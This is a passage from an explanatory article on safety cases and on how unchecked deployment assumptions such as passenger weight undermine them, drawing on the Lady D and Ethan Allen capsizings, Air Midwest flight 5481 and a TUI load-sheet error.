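# How safety cases fail when deployment assumptions such as load or usage are unverified

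## What is a safety case, and what does it assume about use?

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms operate under safety cases, and researchers have proposed them for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A lot of safety work is much simpler, such as a one-day stability test on a tour boat or a load calculation for a bridge. Safety assessment is the general term for any work, including a safety case, that concludes that a system is safe enough to use.

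A safety case's conclusion that a system is safe depends on conditions of use. A boat is safe with a certain number of passengers of a given weight, a machine for a certain number of running hours, and a piece of software when used by certain kinds of people. If nobody checks that these conditions hold in service, the conclusion can become false even though the system has not changed.

### The parts of a safety case

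Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, describes a safety case as a clear and defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe to operate in a particular context". He writes "acceptably" because absolute safety is unattainable. He specifies a context because almost anything can be dangerous if used wrongly. His example is a house brick, which nobody could argue is safe in general.

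A safety case has four parts. The claim is what the author wants to establish. The evidence is test results, analyses and service records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Kelly, who had reviewed a number of safety cases, found that authors often neglected the argument, supplying hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of how smaller failures combine into an accident) and leaving the reader to guess what they proved. The context defines the use and surroundings to which the claim applies.

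Many authors draw these parts as a diagram in a standard notation. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) has a symbol for assumptions and defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". In one of its examples, the argument that engineers have eliminated all hazards depends on the assumption that they identified all the credible ones. An assumption attached to a claim applies to the whole argument beneath it, so if the assumption is false, that argument no longer supports the claim, however good the tests were.

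A deployment assumption is an assumption about the conditions of real use that the assessment relies on but does not itself prove. The word "intentionally" in the notation's definition describes the good case, where the author knows the assumption is there, but often the author does not know.

Safety cases spread largely after disasters. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the first ones to the British nuclear industry in 1965, eight years after the Windscale fire. Offshore oil and gas adopted them after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross escalator fire in 1987 and the Clapham derailment in 1988. High-rise housing is the latest addition, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviews British practice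 in the automotive, civil aviation, defence, nuclear, petrochemical and railway industries, and describes a general shift in regulation. Regulators used to write detailed technical rules, and operators claimed safety by complying with them. Now regulators set goals, and operators have to argue that their systems meet them.

It is hard to establish whether safety cases have made anyone safer. Sujan and colleagues report the criticism that they can encourage a tick-box attitude, and Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt them because they look sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* lists a more modest benefit, "making the implicit explicit", which is the benefit that matters most for assumptions about use.

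Definitions in the AI literature also tie safety to a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) requires that a system be safe enough "in a given operational context", which includes who can use the model and how. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adds a time limit, the deployment window, and calls for a reassessment if deployment runs longer.

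### A boat with 25 people

Suppose someone claims that an American tour boat is safe with 25 people. For many boats up to 65 feet long, the evidence can come from a simplified stability proof test. *Intact Stability and Seaworthiness*, a part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, gives the details. The boat must be complete, with its fuel and water tanks about three-quarters full. While a Coast Guard inspector watches, the testers load the boat with weights that simulate the passengers, the crew and any other variable load, as the U.S. Coast Guard's *Simplified Stability* explains.

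The testers cannot weigh future passengers, so they assume a weight per person. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Passenger Weight and Inspected Vessel Stability Requirements* (2010) set it at 185 pounds (84 kg). At that weight, 25 people total 25 × 185 = 4,625 pounds, not counting the crew.

Next the boat has to withstand a heeling moment, which measures how strongly a load tips it sideways: a force multiplied by its distance from the point about which the boat turns. The testers work out one moment for wind and one for people, and apply the greater. The moment for people is

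M = W × B / 6

where W is the weight of the passengers and B is the width of the deck open to them. This is the moment that arises if everybody crowds, evenly spread, into two-thirds of the deck's width on one side. With a deck 12 feet wide, M = 4,625 × 12 / 6 = 9,250 foot-pounds.

The boat passes if it does not lean too far. The limit depends on freeboard, the height from the waterline to the edge of the deck. On a boat with a flush deck, no more than half the freeboard may go under water, and the boat may never lean more than 14 degrees. Suppose this boat has 24 inches of freeboard and the people on board create a greater heeling moment than the wind does. If 11.5 inches go under, the boat passes, because the limit is 12 inches.

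The boat example has all the parts of a safety case. The claim is that the boat is safe with 25 people, the evidence is the measured 11.5 inches, and the context is the boat's route and service. The argument is that a boat that stays within the limit under the test load will also stay within it under the real load. This holds only if 25 real passengers weigh no more than the 25 assumed in the test, which is a deployment assumption that the claim doesn't state.

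The regulation requires an assumed weight per person that is "representative of the passengers and crew on board" in the intended service, but daily operation does little to test whether it is. The owner normally has to tell the boat's master the total test weight and the number of people it covers, and both must then work out the load on each trip from an assumed weight per person. In effect, the master counts the people on board and multiplies by that weight. If the assumed weight is 185 pounds and people actually average 200, the master can't detect the error this way.

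If they do weigh 200 pounds, the load is 5,000 pounds and the moment 10,000 foot-pounds, 8 per cent more than in the test. At small angles a boat's lean grows roughly in proportion to the moment, so about 12.4 inches of the side would now go under. The boat would fail the test on which its approval rests. (The true result would be slightly worse, because the extra weight also sinks the boat deeper and leaves it less freeboard to begin with.)

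This boat has no formal safety case. It has a test result and a certificate or stability letter that sets out what it may carry. Many of the accidents from which engineers have learned about false assumptions also involved boats, aircraft and bridges that had certificates, stability letters or design calculations but no formal safety case. These documents still rest on the same logic as a safety case. Kelly calls a prescriptive requirement a third party's expression of a safety argument, since meeting the requirement implies some degree of safety. For the tour boat, the regulator made the argument once for all boats of its kind, and the owner supplies only the evidence.

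Whoever writes a safety case can, at least in principle, see what the argument assumes, but a boat owner has little reason to look for an assumption built into a rule. If the figure in the rule is wrong, it is wrong for the whole fleet.

### Nominal conditions, the operating envelope and the safety margin

Nominal conditions are the typical or standard conditions used in the calculations or tests. For the boat, these are 25 people of 185 pounds each, with the tanks three-quarters full. The operating envelope is the full range of conditions within which the assessment is claimed to hold. For the boat, that means any 25 people, seated or all standing at one rail, with the tanks full or nearly empty, in any wind likely on its route. Developers of automated vehicles call the envelope the operational design domain.

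Assessors cannot test every point of an envelope, so they choose a severe point and argue that the others are milder. The boat regulation, for example, requires a test load that reproduces "the least stable condition that is likely to occur in service". The load's centre must be at least 30 inches above the deck for seated passengers and 39 inches for standing ones, since a higher load makes a boat easier to tip. For AI systems, Habli and colleagues go further and ask for an argument that the system stays sufficiently safe both within and outside its defined operating context.

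The claim depends on no full load exceeding the 4,625 pounds used in the test. That is false even if passengers do average 185 pounds, because about half of all full trips will carry more than the test load. If individual weights vary with a standard deviation of 40 pounds (a figure chosen for illustration), the total for 25 unrelated people has a standard deviation of 40 × √25 = 200 pounds, and roughly one full trip in six exceeds the test load by more than 200 pounds. A football team would exceed it by much more.

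A safety margin is the gap between the conditions a system meets and those at which it fails, and it absorbs differences of this sort. The boat's limit is half its freeboard, so even at the limit 12 inches of its side stay above water, which leaves room for a gust, a wake or a rush to one rail.

Safety margins can also absorb a wrong assumption about passenger weight. With 200-pound passengers, the boat exceeds its limit in the test position but keeps more than 11 inches dry. On an ordinary trip, with people spread about the deck, it leans far less than that. It can operate this way for years, and the crew will take each uneventful trip as proof that 25 passengers is a safe number. But those trips show only that load, wind and crowding have not yet combined badly enough to cause an accident. The boat now has less margin, so a gust it could once have withstood with a full deck may capsize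 it, even when it is carrying no more than its permitted number of passengers.

A good record in service is weak evidence for the assumptions behind an approval, and a generous margin makes that evidence weaker. This is not a reason to reduce margins, since a thinner margin would only make the accident happen sooner.

### How assumptions go wrong

Some deployment assumptions are wrong from the start. If an owner builds the boat to ferry construction workers with their tools, 185 pounds per person is too low, and anyone who knew the trade could have said so before the test. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, asks people with direct knowledge of the subject to review and agree assumptions early. It suggests listing the assumptions separately so that reviewers can examine them well before they receive the finished report.

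Other assumptions are true at first but later become false. The U.S. Coast Guard raised its figure for average weight in 2010 because the average American had come to weigh significantly more than the regulations assumed. An early review cannot detect such a change because it has not happened yet. ASEMS lists events that should lead to a revision of the safety case, including new activities, a change of role or operating environment, and use beyond the original design intent or design life. This list works well for changes that happen on a particular day, but average weight rises over decades, so there is no single day on which it would prompt a revision. The same guidance warns that safe systems can become unsafe over time, and it tells those responsible to keep trying to refute the safety case for as long as the system is in service.

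Some assumptions have never been checked. An owner who has never weighed a passenger does not know whether the 185-pound figure was wrong from the beginning, has gone out of date or is still correct. If it is correct, the boat is as safe as its certificate implies, but the owner has been lucky. "Unchecked" describes only what people know, so an unchecked assumption may also have been wrong from the beginning or gone out of date. The remedy is to check it, which is simpler than the remedy for either of those faults.

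The tour boat with 200-pound passengers is in a state of silent failure, meaning that its assessment no longer holds but nothing in daily operation shows it. On the figures above, this began when the average passenger weight passed about 193 pounds, at which the immersed part of the side reaches 12 inches. The boat still ran normally, and its certificate did not change. A silent failure may never lead to an accident, and this boat might retire after thirty years without one. But unless an accident happens, only measuring real use will reveal the failure, which for a passenger boat means weighing the passengers.

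## What happened when passengers outgrew the boat stability rules?

Two American passenger boats capsized, the water taxi *Lady D* in March 2004 and the tour boat *Ethan Allen* in October 2005, killing 25 people in total. Neither boat carried more people than its certificate allowed, but the rules behind those certificates assumed an average weight of 140 pounds (64 kg) per person. People on the *Lady D* averaged 168 pounds, and those on the *Ethan Allen* averaged almost 178.

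Older mistakes caused most of the excess load on each boat, as both certificates allowed far too many people even at 140 pounds each. Passengers had clearly outgrown the rules, but their added weight made up less than a third of the excess on either boat.

### The Lady D

The *Lady D* carried visitors around Baltimore harbour. It was 36 feet long and 8 feet wide, with an enclosed cabin on a deck resting on two sealed aluminium tubes called pontoons. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed its last trip almost minute by minute in *Capsizing of U.S. Small Passenger Vessel Lady D* (2006).

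On the afternoon of 6 March the boat called at Fort McHenry. The mate counted the passengers as they sat down and stopped at 23. With the two crew, that made 25 people, the most the certificate allowed, so two couples had to stay on the pier. The master checked the count and backed the boat away at about 3:54.

The wind picked up as the master left. The company's senior captain radioed all boats to tie up until the storm had passed. The office manager then radioed that the worst of it seemed likely to miss them, though her radar image was probably some minutes old. Out in the channel, wind on the port side tipped the boat to starboard. Passengers on the low side moved across to right it, which helped, and the master turned into the wind. The mate asked them to go back to their bench. Moments later, at 3:58, the boat heeled to starboard again and capsized. Naval reservists who had been watching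 from the shore arrived in a landing craft within eight minutes and used its bow ramp to lift one side of the wreck, which freed three people. Five passengers drowned in the 44°F (7°C) water.

The NTSB found nothing wrong with the engine or the steering, and no hull damage from before the accident. It attributed the capsizing to a lack of stability caused by overloading. The crew had counted the passengers correctly and had just left people behind to stay within the limit, but the limit itself was too high.

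### Two stability tests and one assumed weight

The Coast Guard introduced its simplified stability test in 1957, under a law that Congress passed after the fishing boat *Pelican*, designed for 30 people, capsized with 64 on board. The new rules covered many existing small boats. Large ships had to undergo an inclining experiment, in which a naval architect heels the vessel to several angles and calculates its centre of gravity, but the Coast Guard wanted a simpler test for boats of simple design. The circular that introduced the test also set the assumed weight per person at 160 pounds, or 140 on protected waters, where the Coast Guard expected passengers to be a mix of men, women and children. Both figures still applied in 2004.

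The tour boat in the earlier example took the version of the test for monohulls, ordinary boats with a single hull, in which the moment for people is W × B / 6. In the late 1960s the Coast Guard wrote a second version for pontoon boats. In this one the testers move the whole load from the centreline to the edge of the deck, a distance of half the width, so the moment is

M = W × B / 2

which is three times as large. The pontoon beneath the load must keep at least half of its reserve buoyancy, meaning the part of its volume that was still above water. The testers then shift the load towards one end of the boat, and the edge of the deck there has to stay dry.

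Pontoon boats need a harsher test because a mild one measures them only in the range where they perform best. Their wide base makes them very stiff at first, so a moderate push hardly tilts them. But once one pontoon is fully submerged, it can't add any more buoyancy, and the boat's resistance to tipping quickly disappears. A monohull generally keeps resisting through a much larger angle.

For 25 people weighing 140 pounds each on a deck 8 feet wide, the monohull formula gives 3,500 × 8 / 6, or about 4,670 foot-pounds, and the pontoon formula gives 14,000.

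### One wrong test and four approvals

The *Lady D* never took either test. Its limit of 25 people came from a test of a similar boat, the *Fells Point Princess*, on 12 August 1992, with a Coast Guard inspector present to check the procedure. The testers used the monohull form and calculated a passenger moment that was much too small. They applied the wind moment because it was larger than that figure, but the correct passenger moment would have been larger still. The boat passed, and the Coast Guard certificated it for 25 people.

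Three more boats of the same size followed: the *Raven*, the *Lady D* in 1996 and the *Misty Harbor II*. The Coast Guard treated them as sister vessels and gave each the same limit without a test. This is inherited approval, where a system is permitted because somebody tested a similar or earlier one. It's reasonable if the systems are alike. Under Coast Guard guidance, sister vessels were supposed to be built at the same shipyard, within about two years of each other and from the same basic drawings.

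These boats did not meet that standard. A private individual built the *Fells Point Princess* in his backyard, and a commercial yard built the other three. The first two boats had open-sided cabins, while the *Lady D* and the *Misty Harbor II* had glass windows and doors. Those on the *Lady D* weighed more than 400 pounds, nearly as much as three passengers at the assumed weight.

According to the Coast Guard's files, the *Lady D* received its limit as a sister of the *Raven*, based on the *Raven*'s stability test. Officials could not find that test after the accident, and they eventually established that nobody had ever carried one out. The *Raven* had its own approval only as a sister of the *Fells Point Princess*. The only real test in this chain of approvals was of a different boat and on the wrong form.

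After the capsizing, the Coast Guard reassessed the other three boats. It found that the *Fells Point Princess*, by then renamed, could carry 15 people, the *Raven* 19 and the *Misty Harbor II* 15. The NTSB argues that a proper test of the *Lady D* in 1996 would have given a result so far from 25 that the Coast Guard would probably have noticed the earlier mistake. That seems right, and it is the strongest reason to distrust inherited approval, which spread one error to three more boats and also removed the tests that might have revealed it.

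Even the correct pontoon test included no calculation for wind. By 2004 the Coast Guard no longer had any documents explaining how the test came about, but officials thought it left out wind because early pontoon boats were open decks with handrails, which a crowd at one side would always tip more than the wind could. Builders later added roofs and cabins, which catch the wind and raise the centre of gravity, but the test stayed the same. The Coast Guard added a wind calculation in October 2004. A study by its staff the following year found that pontoon boats of certain shapes could pass the simplified test and still fail the Coast Guard's more detailed stability rules.

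### What the extra load did to the boat

When a boat floats upright, its weight acts down through its centre of gravity, and the water pushes up through the centre of the submerged volume, on the same vertical line. When the boat leans, the submerged volume changes shape and its centre moves towards the low side. The two forces are no longer in line, so together they turn the boat back upright. The horizontal distance between them is the righting arm. The moment that resists tipping is the righting arm multiplied by the weight of the boat and everything on it.

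The righting arm is zero when the boat is level. As the boat leans, the arm grows to a maximum, then shrinks to zero again at the angle that marks the end of the range of stability. Beyond that angle, the boat's own weight pulls it further over, and it capsizes even if the wind drops.

The NTSB's contractor, Alion Science and Technology, calculated both quantities for the *Lady D* under three loads. It also calculated the righting energy left in a steady wind on the side of the boat. This energy, measured in foot-degrees, is the area under the righting-arm curve after subtracting the effect of the wind. It indicates how much more the boat can absorb from gusts, waves and moving passengers.

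| Load | Total weight | Maximum righting arm | Range of stability | Energy left at 30 knots | At 40 knots | At 50 knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 people at 140 lb (correct limit under the pontoon test) | 1,960 lb | 1.9 ft | 48° | 37 | 28 | 17 |
| 25 people at 140 lb (the certificate) | 3,500 lb | 1.1 ft | 45° | 17 | 10 | 4 |
| 25 people at 168.4 lb (the accident) | 4,210 lb | 0.7 ft | 33° | 6 | 2 | none: capsizes |

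The boat was carrying more than twice its correct load. In a steady 40-knot wind and flat water, it would have stayed upright, leaning about 6 degrees with just under 2 inches of freeboard. But in that wind, anything that pushed it past about 22 degrees would have capsized it.

Because the water was not flat, the contractor ran a more realistic simulation with waves of 1.25 feet and a steady wind of 25 knots gusting to 42, all striking the side of the boat. It ran the simulation 20 times with random variations, and the boat capsized within a minute every time.

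The simulated boat never changed its heading, whereas a real master would try to turn into the wind, as this boat's master did. The simulation also left out passengers moving about, which could have raised or lowered the boat's chance of surviving. The result therefore shows that the boat was very unlikely to survive those conditions side-on, but not how likely it was to survive the actual trip.

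### Protected waters and the master's decision

The contractor then simulated the boat with its correct load of 14 people at 140 pounds each. With its side exposed to similar wind and waves for 30 minutes, it capsized in 9 of 40 runs. That was far better than the earlier runs, in which it capsized 20 out of 20 times within a minute, and the real boat was out for only about four minutes. Still, a boat that met every requirement of the pontoon test could have capsized that afternoon.

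The test and the 140-pound figure were for boats on protected waters. Federal rules defined these as sheltered waters "presenting no special hazards", such as most rivers, harbours and lakes. The definition set no limit on wind or waves, so Baltimore harbour was still legally protected water in a 41-knot gust. Anyone who took the certificate to mean that a boat was safe would have had to assume that the weather in such places stays mild.

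The Coast Guard certified the *Lady D* to operate up to 1,000 feet from shore "under reasonable operating conditions" and left the master to decide what was reasonable. The NTSB complained that this wording gave no objective guidance.

This master had less information than he needed. The forecast he had seen that morning was for sun. While docked at the fort, he noticed dark clouds but judged them too distant to matter. People were still waiting on the pier, and he told the employee there that he would return for them as soon as possible. When he left, the weather met none of the company's criteria for staying at the dock. A small craft advisory, which warns of sustained winds and frequent gusts of 18 to 33 knots, had been in force since the day before. The National Weather Service did not issue a specific warning of the storm until 4:05, seven minutes after the boat capsized, although the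 NTSB thinks the service's forecasters had the data to warn boats before the *Lady D* left.

Although the decision to sail can be faulted, the NTSB did not list it among the causes, and the load figures support that judgement. The master's rule of thumb was that winds of 35 knots or less were acceptable, which matched company guidance as he understood it. A safe wind limit depends on the boat's stability. In a steady 30-knot wind, the boat as loaded that day had about a sixth of the reserve energy it would have had with 14 people aboard. Neither he nor the company had any reason to suspect this, because on paper the boat had passed its stability test.

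The Coast Guard's study team later recommended that pontoon boats stay in port when the wind exceeds 16 knots or, alternatively, when a small craft advisory is in force. Under the second rule, the *Lady D* would not have carried passengers on 6 March.

### Eight years without trouble

The *Lady D* had by then worked in Baltimore harbour for eight years without a major incident. Its owner at the time of the accident carried about 200,000 passengers a year across its fleet, and the NTSB thinks the boat had most likely sailed fully loaded before, in good and bad weather. The Coast Guard searched its electronic casualty records back to 1981 and found no other capsizing of a commercial pontoon passenger boat.

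All four boats in the series had run much the same risk throughout those years, but until 6 March none had been full and far from shelter in weather like that day's.

The master's own experience misled him and was probably worthless as evidence about the boat. He sincerely believed that the *Lady D* had carried him through winds of 40 and perhaps 50 knots. He told investigators that "the boat was leaning" but that he had put it into the wind and it had been fine. Yet he also said that he had never met conditions like those of the accident, in which the gusts stayed well below 50 knots. The NTSB concluded that he had probably overestimated the earlier winds. Its contractor's figures support this for a full boat caught side-on, since a steady 50-knot wind would have turned the *Lady D* over with the accident load.

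The 1960 federal rules allowed the same mistake. An official could waive the stability requirements for a boat of a type and structure "which experience has demonstrated is safe for the proposed service". Because that standard relied on past experience, the *Lady D* could have met it until the day it capsized.

The Coast Guard was slow to change its assumed passenger weight after the accident. In a memorandum to its field offices, headquarters conceded that Americans had grown heavier but kept the figure of 140 pounds because it was in the regulations. It added that the simplified tests were conservative and that part of their safety margin would make up for the low weight. That margin was meant for gusts and wakes, and headquarters was now relying on some of it to offset an assumption it knew to be false. In December 2004 the NTSB recommended either using 174 pounds, a figure taken from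 aviation guidance, or limiting the actual weight aboard. The Coast Guard accepted the need for a new figure in April 2005 and set up a working group, but it was still considering the matter when the next boat capsized.

### The Ethan Allen

On 2 October 2005, a group of senior citizens from Michigan boarded the *Ethan Allen*, a 38-foot fibreglass monohull, for a one-hour cruise on Lake George, New York. The NTSB's *Capsizing of New York State-Certificated Vessel Ethan Allen* (2006) describes calm water and weather that the passengers called perfect.

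The port benches seated three people each and the starboard benches two, and the first passengers to board chose the port side for the view. After seven to ten of them had sat down, the boat leaned noticeably at the dock, and somebody shouted that people had to sit on the other side. Two women stayed ashore because the boat looked crowded, and a third saw it leaning and decided it wasn't safe. When everybody was seated, the people on the port side weighed a total of 5,088 pounds and those on the starboard side 3,434.

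The operator told investigators that the boat had been level and had about its normal freeboard. He may well have been right, but he took it out with a full load several times each season, so he was used to seeing it overloaded.

The boat left with 47 passengers and the operator, but without the deckhand its certificate required when it carried more than 20 passengers. Shortly before three o'clock, the operator began a turn to the right at about 8 miles per hour. At about the same time, a wave from another vessel reached the boat from the starboard side. The wave's size is unknown. The operator put it at two and a half to three feet, one passenger put it at several inches, and a boater 50 to 75 yards away saw no wave hit the boat. The boat rolled to port, people slid across the benches onto those below them, and within seconds the boat overturned, killing 20 passengers.

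The certificate allowed 48 passengers, which was about right for the boat as first built. It left the yard in 1964 without a roof and probably passed a simplified stability test in 1966, though investigators could not find the stability letter that would have recorded the result. Some time before 1979, somebody added a canvas canopy on a metal frame. In 1979 a cruise company bought the boat and moved it to Lake George, where state rather than federal rules applied. New York officials based their certificate partly on the Coast Guard's last one and did not ask for a test. In 1989 the company replaced the canvas with a wooden canopy and windows, and again nobody reassessed the boat. Federal rules required approval for changes that might affect safety, and under a New York manual, owners had to report major alterations promptly. Neither clearly required a new stability test, and the NTSB named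 that gap as a contributing cause.

According to Professional Mariner's *NTSB Forensic Engineering Analysis of Ethan Allen*, the old drawings and calculations contradicted each other, so the contractor, JMS Naval Architects, scanned the hull with a laser, built a computer model and calculated a safe load for each version of the boat. Henry's staff presentation for the NTSB, *M/V Ethan Allen*, lists the results at 140 pounds per person under two sets of federal rules, the simplified test and Subchapter S. Subchapter S contains more detailed calculations that an owner may use if a boat fails the simplified test.

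| Version of the boat | Simplified test | Subchapter S |
|---|---|---|
| 1964, no canopy | 48 passengers | 58 people |
| Metal and canvas canopy | none | none |
| 1989, wooden canopy | none | 14 people |

A canopy weighs little compared with a load of passengers, but it catches the wind and sits high up, where weight reduces stability most. The wooden canopy was about 15 inches lower than the one it replaced, which may be why the boat regained a little capacity in 1989. If these figures are correct, the *Ethan Allen* was at its most dangerous long before the accident. For at least ten years up to 1989, it was certified for 48 passengers, although neither set of rules would have allowed it to carry any. Henry reports no known incidents from any period.

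On its last trip the boat had about a third of the righting energy that the federal criteria required. Capsizing was still not inevitable. JMS simulated different speeds, headings, waves and passenger movements, and the boat never rolled more than about 15 degrees. NTSB staff pieced together the final sequence from testimony, the wreck and the stability study. In their account, the boat already leaned 2 degrees to port, the sharp turn and the wave made it lean further, and then the passengers slid. This sequence is plausible, but no simulation reproduced it, so it deserves less confidence than the finding that the boat was badly overloaded.

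### How much of the excess came from heavier passengers?

On the *Lady D*, carrying 25 people instead of 14 added 1,540 pounds at 140 pounds each. The difference between 140 pounds and the real average weight added another 710. So about two-thirds of the excess came from certifying the boat for too many people, and one-third came from people weighing more than 140 pounds on average. For the *Ethan Allen*, Henry puts the shares at roughly three-quarters and one-quarter.

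Passenger weight was the smaller part of the increase in either order of calculation, but its exact share depends on the order. If the calculation starts with 14 people on the *Lady D*, raising them to their true weight adds about 400 pounds. Adding 11 more people at 168 pounds each then brings the share due to heavier passengers down to less than a fifth. The same procedure brings it below a tenth on the *Ethan Allen*.

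Whether the *Lady D* carried too many people depends on which stability test is applied. The correct capacity was 14 for both boats, but this was a coincidence. The *Lady D*'s figure comes from the simplified pontoon test, while the *Ethan Allen*'s comes from Subchapter S, because the simplified test allowed nobody aboard. Coast Guard staff calculated that the *Lady D* would have met the Subchapter S criteria with 25 people of 140 pounds, but failed with 25 people of 168 pounds, when it had only 70 per cent of the required righting energy. The NTSB accepts that the owner could have submitted such calculations and that the Coast Guard would have approved 25 people. On that reading, the number of people was lawful and the only problem was their weight.

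The simplified pontoon test still seems the better way to set a passenger limit for the *Lady D*. The staff calculations were subject to review, and the same rules allowed only 21 people on the *Misty Harbor II*, the boat most similar in design. The boat sometimes capsized in simulations with only 14 people aboard, which gives little reason to think 25 was safe. But the claim that weight was the lesser cause is better supported for the *Ethan Allen*, where 14 was the higher of the two limits.

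The danger each factor added was also not proportional to the weight it added. On the *Lady D*, the 11 extra people reduced the range of stability by 3 degrees, and the extra weight per person reduced it by another 12. The boat could barely have withstood a steady 50-knot wind at its certified load, and could not have withstood one at its actual load. Earlier mistakes had already used up the margin, so each additional pound from heavier passengers reduced stability more. The Coast Guard's study team was more cautious. It calculated that the difference in weight per person lowered the boat by about an inch, but said it could not determine whether that inch would have changed the outcome.

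Correcting only the assumed passenger weight before 2004 would still have left both boats' limits too high. At 174 pounds per person, the *Lady D*'s certified load of 3,500 pounds would have allowed 20 people instead of 25, but the correct load of 1,960 pounds allows only 11. If the *Ethan Allen*'s approved load is taken as 48 people at 140 pounds, its limit would have fallen to 38, when it should also have been 11. The Coast Guard eventually raised the assumed weight to 185 pounds, and the NTSB also proposed a hull mark to show crews when a boat sits too low. On the *Lady D*, that mark would have been at the waterline for 3,500 pounds, which was about an inch under water on the afternoon of the accident. With five fewer people aboard, the mark would have been at or above the water, even though the boat would still have carried about 1,400 pounds too much.

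## Have wrong load assumptions caused failures in aircraft, cargo ships and bridges?

Wrong assumptions about passenger weight helped to capsize the passenger boats *Lady D* and *Ethan Allen*, and a similar assumption contributed to an airliner crash that killed 21 people in 2003. By contrast, a British holiday jet took off in 2020 more than a tonne heavier than its crew believed and flew normally. Misdeclared cargo played a small part in the hull failure of the container ship *MSC Napoli* in 2007. In London in 2000, walkers made a new footbridge sway so badly that it closed after two days, although nothing had broken. In each case the outcome depended on how much of the safety margin the error used up and on what else was wrong at the time.

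### Average weights and a misrigged elevator

Air Midwest flight 5481 left Charlotte, North Carolina, on the morning of 8 January 2003 with 19 passengers and two pilots. Just after takeoff the aircraft, a twin-propeller Beech 1900D, began to pitch up. Both pilots tried to push the nose down, but it kept rising until it pointed 54 degrees above the horizon. The aircraft stalled, fell from about 1,150 feet and hit a hangar less than a minute after the captain had called for takeoff power, killing everyone on board.

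An aircraft has to stay within limits for both weight and balance. Engineers describe balance by the position of the centre of gravity, given as a percentage of the wing's average width from front to back. A higher percentage means a more tail-heavy aircraft. Under a programme approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the pilots used standard weights rather than weighing anyone. They counted 175 pounds (79 kg) for each adult in winter, including carry-on bags, and 25 pounds for each checked bag. NTSB's *Loss of Pitch Control During Takeoff* (2004) compared the result with the investigators' own estimate.

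| | Limit | Crew's calculation | Investigators' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff weight | 17,120 lb | 17,028 lb | 17,700 lb (± 200) |
| Centre of gravity | 40% | 37.8% | 45.5% (± 2) |

The aircraft was about 580 pounds too heavy and its centre of gravity was well behind the rear limit, although on paper it was within both limits.

The investigators first added up the weights they could establish, including the passengers' weights from the medical examiner and the weight of the baggage, which they dried because it was soaked in firefighting foam. This gave a minimum of 17,443 pounds, since the fire had destroyed some of what was on board. To get a better estimate, they calculated the aircraft's weight from its acceleration along the runway, using data from the flight recorder. They tested this method on three flights of known weight, and it was wrong by at most 210 pounds.

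The crew made some small errors. Two bags were unusually heavy, and the captain reportedly accepted them because one passenger was a child, but the crew then counted the child as an adult. Even after the NTSB corrected for the bags, the child and some extra fuel, the calculation put the aircraft within both limits. The lead investigator, Lorenda Ward, told a public hearing that the crew had "filled out the paperwork properly, but that the assumptions used were incorrect", according to AINonline's *Misrigged elevator and tail heavy condition spelled doom* (2008).

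A survey after the crash found that the assumed average weights were too low. Plane & Pilot's *Checks & Balances* gives the new averages as 195.63 pounds for an adult with carry-on bags, 20.63 more than before, and 28.81 pounds for a checked bag, 3.81 more. The baggage weight on the crew's form corresponds to 31 bags at the old average. At the new averages, 19 passengers and 31 bags would have weighed about 510 pounds more than the form allowed for them, enough to put the aircraft some 400 pounds over its limit. The 510 pounds account for about three-quarters of the gap between the crew's figure and the investigators' estimate, and the rest is smaller than the uncertainty in that estimate. Flight 5481 would therefore have been overweight even with passengers and bags of average weight, although the crew's form showed it within the limit.

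The loading caused the crash only in combination with a maintenance error. The elevator, a hinged surface on the tail, raises and lowers the nose, and a tail-heavy aircraft needs more downward elevator to stop its nose from rising. On a Beech 1900D, the elevator should be able to move at least 14 degrees down. Two nights before the crash, a mechanic in training for the task had adjusted the tension of the elevator cables. He skipped several steps of the procedure with his inspector's agreement, and afterwards the elevator could move only about 7 degrees down. The NTSB calculated that flight 5481 needed 9 to 10 degrees to climb under control, which a correctly rigged elevator would have provided with about 4 degrees to spare.

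It's harder to say whether the aircraft could have flown with the faulty elevator if it had been loaded as its paperwork stated. The investigators found that moving the centre of gravity forward by two percentage points reduced the elevator needed by slightly less than a degree. At that rate, with the centre of gravity at the 37.8 per cent shown on the crew's form, the aircraft would have needed about 6 degrees of elevator, which was just achievable. This is only a rough estimate because it extrapolates well beyond the range the investigators calculated.

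The aircraft's earlier flights are better evidence. On 27 December, before the maintenance, it flew from Lynchburg, Virginia, to Charlotte with 19 passengers, 820 pounds of cargo and a calculated centre of gravity of 37.8 per cent, the same figures as flight 5481. It had its full elevator travel and landed safely, though nobody knows what those passengers weighed. Flight 5481 was the first to combine the faulty elevator with a full cabin. The aircraft had landed safely on all nine earlier flights after the maintenance, but none had more than 15 passengers or a calculated centre of gravity behind 25.9 per cent. The pilot who handed the aircraft over after the first of them called it "a good flying airplane". The last, which arrived in Charlotte on the morning of the crash, had needed 6 to 6.5 of the 7 degrees of elevator travel available, but its pilots noticed nothing unusual.

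### An error that stayed inside the margin

On 21 July 2020 a TUI Boeing 737 flew from Birmingham to Palma de Mallorca with 187 passengers. TUI had upgraded the check-in system that produces the load sheet, the document that gives pilots the aircraft's weight. The new software treated anyone with the title "Miss" as a child, because that was what the title meant in the country where the programmers worked. It therefore counted 38 women at 35 kg each instead of 69 kg. The weight on the load sheet was 1,244 kg too low, on a true takeoff weight of about 66 tonnes, according to the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's report *Boeing 737-8K5, G-TAWG* (2021).

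The pilots used the false weight to calculate their takeoff speeds and thrust, and the speeds came out one knot too low. They set the thrust at 88.3 per cent, measured by how fast the engine's fan turns, but the true weight would have given 88.9. Because the wind was light and variable, they had cautiously entered a 5-knot tailwind in the calculation. The air was in fact calm, and in calm air the regulations required only 88.2 per cent for the true weight, a tenth of a percentage point less than the pilots had set.

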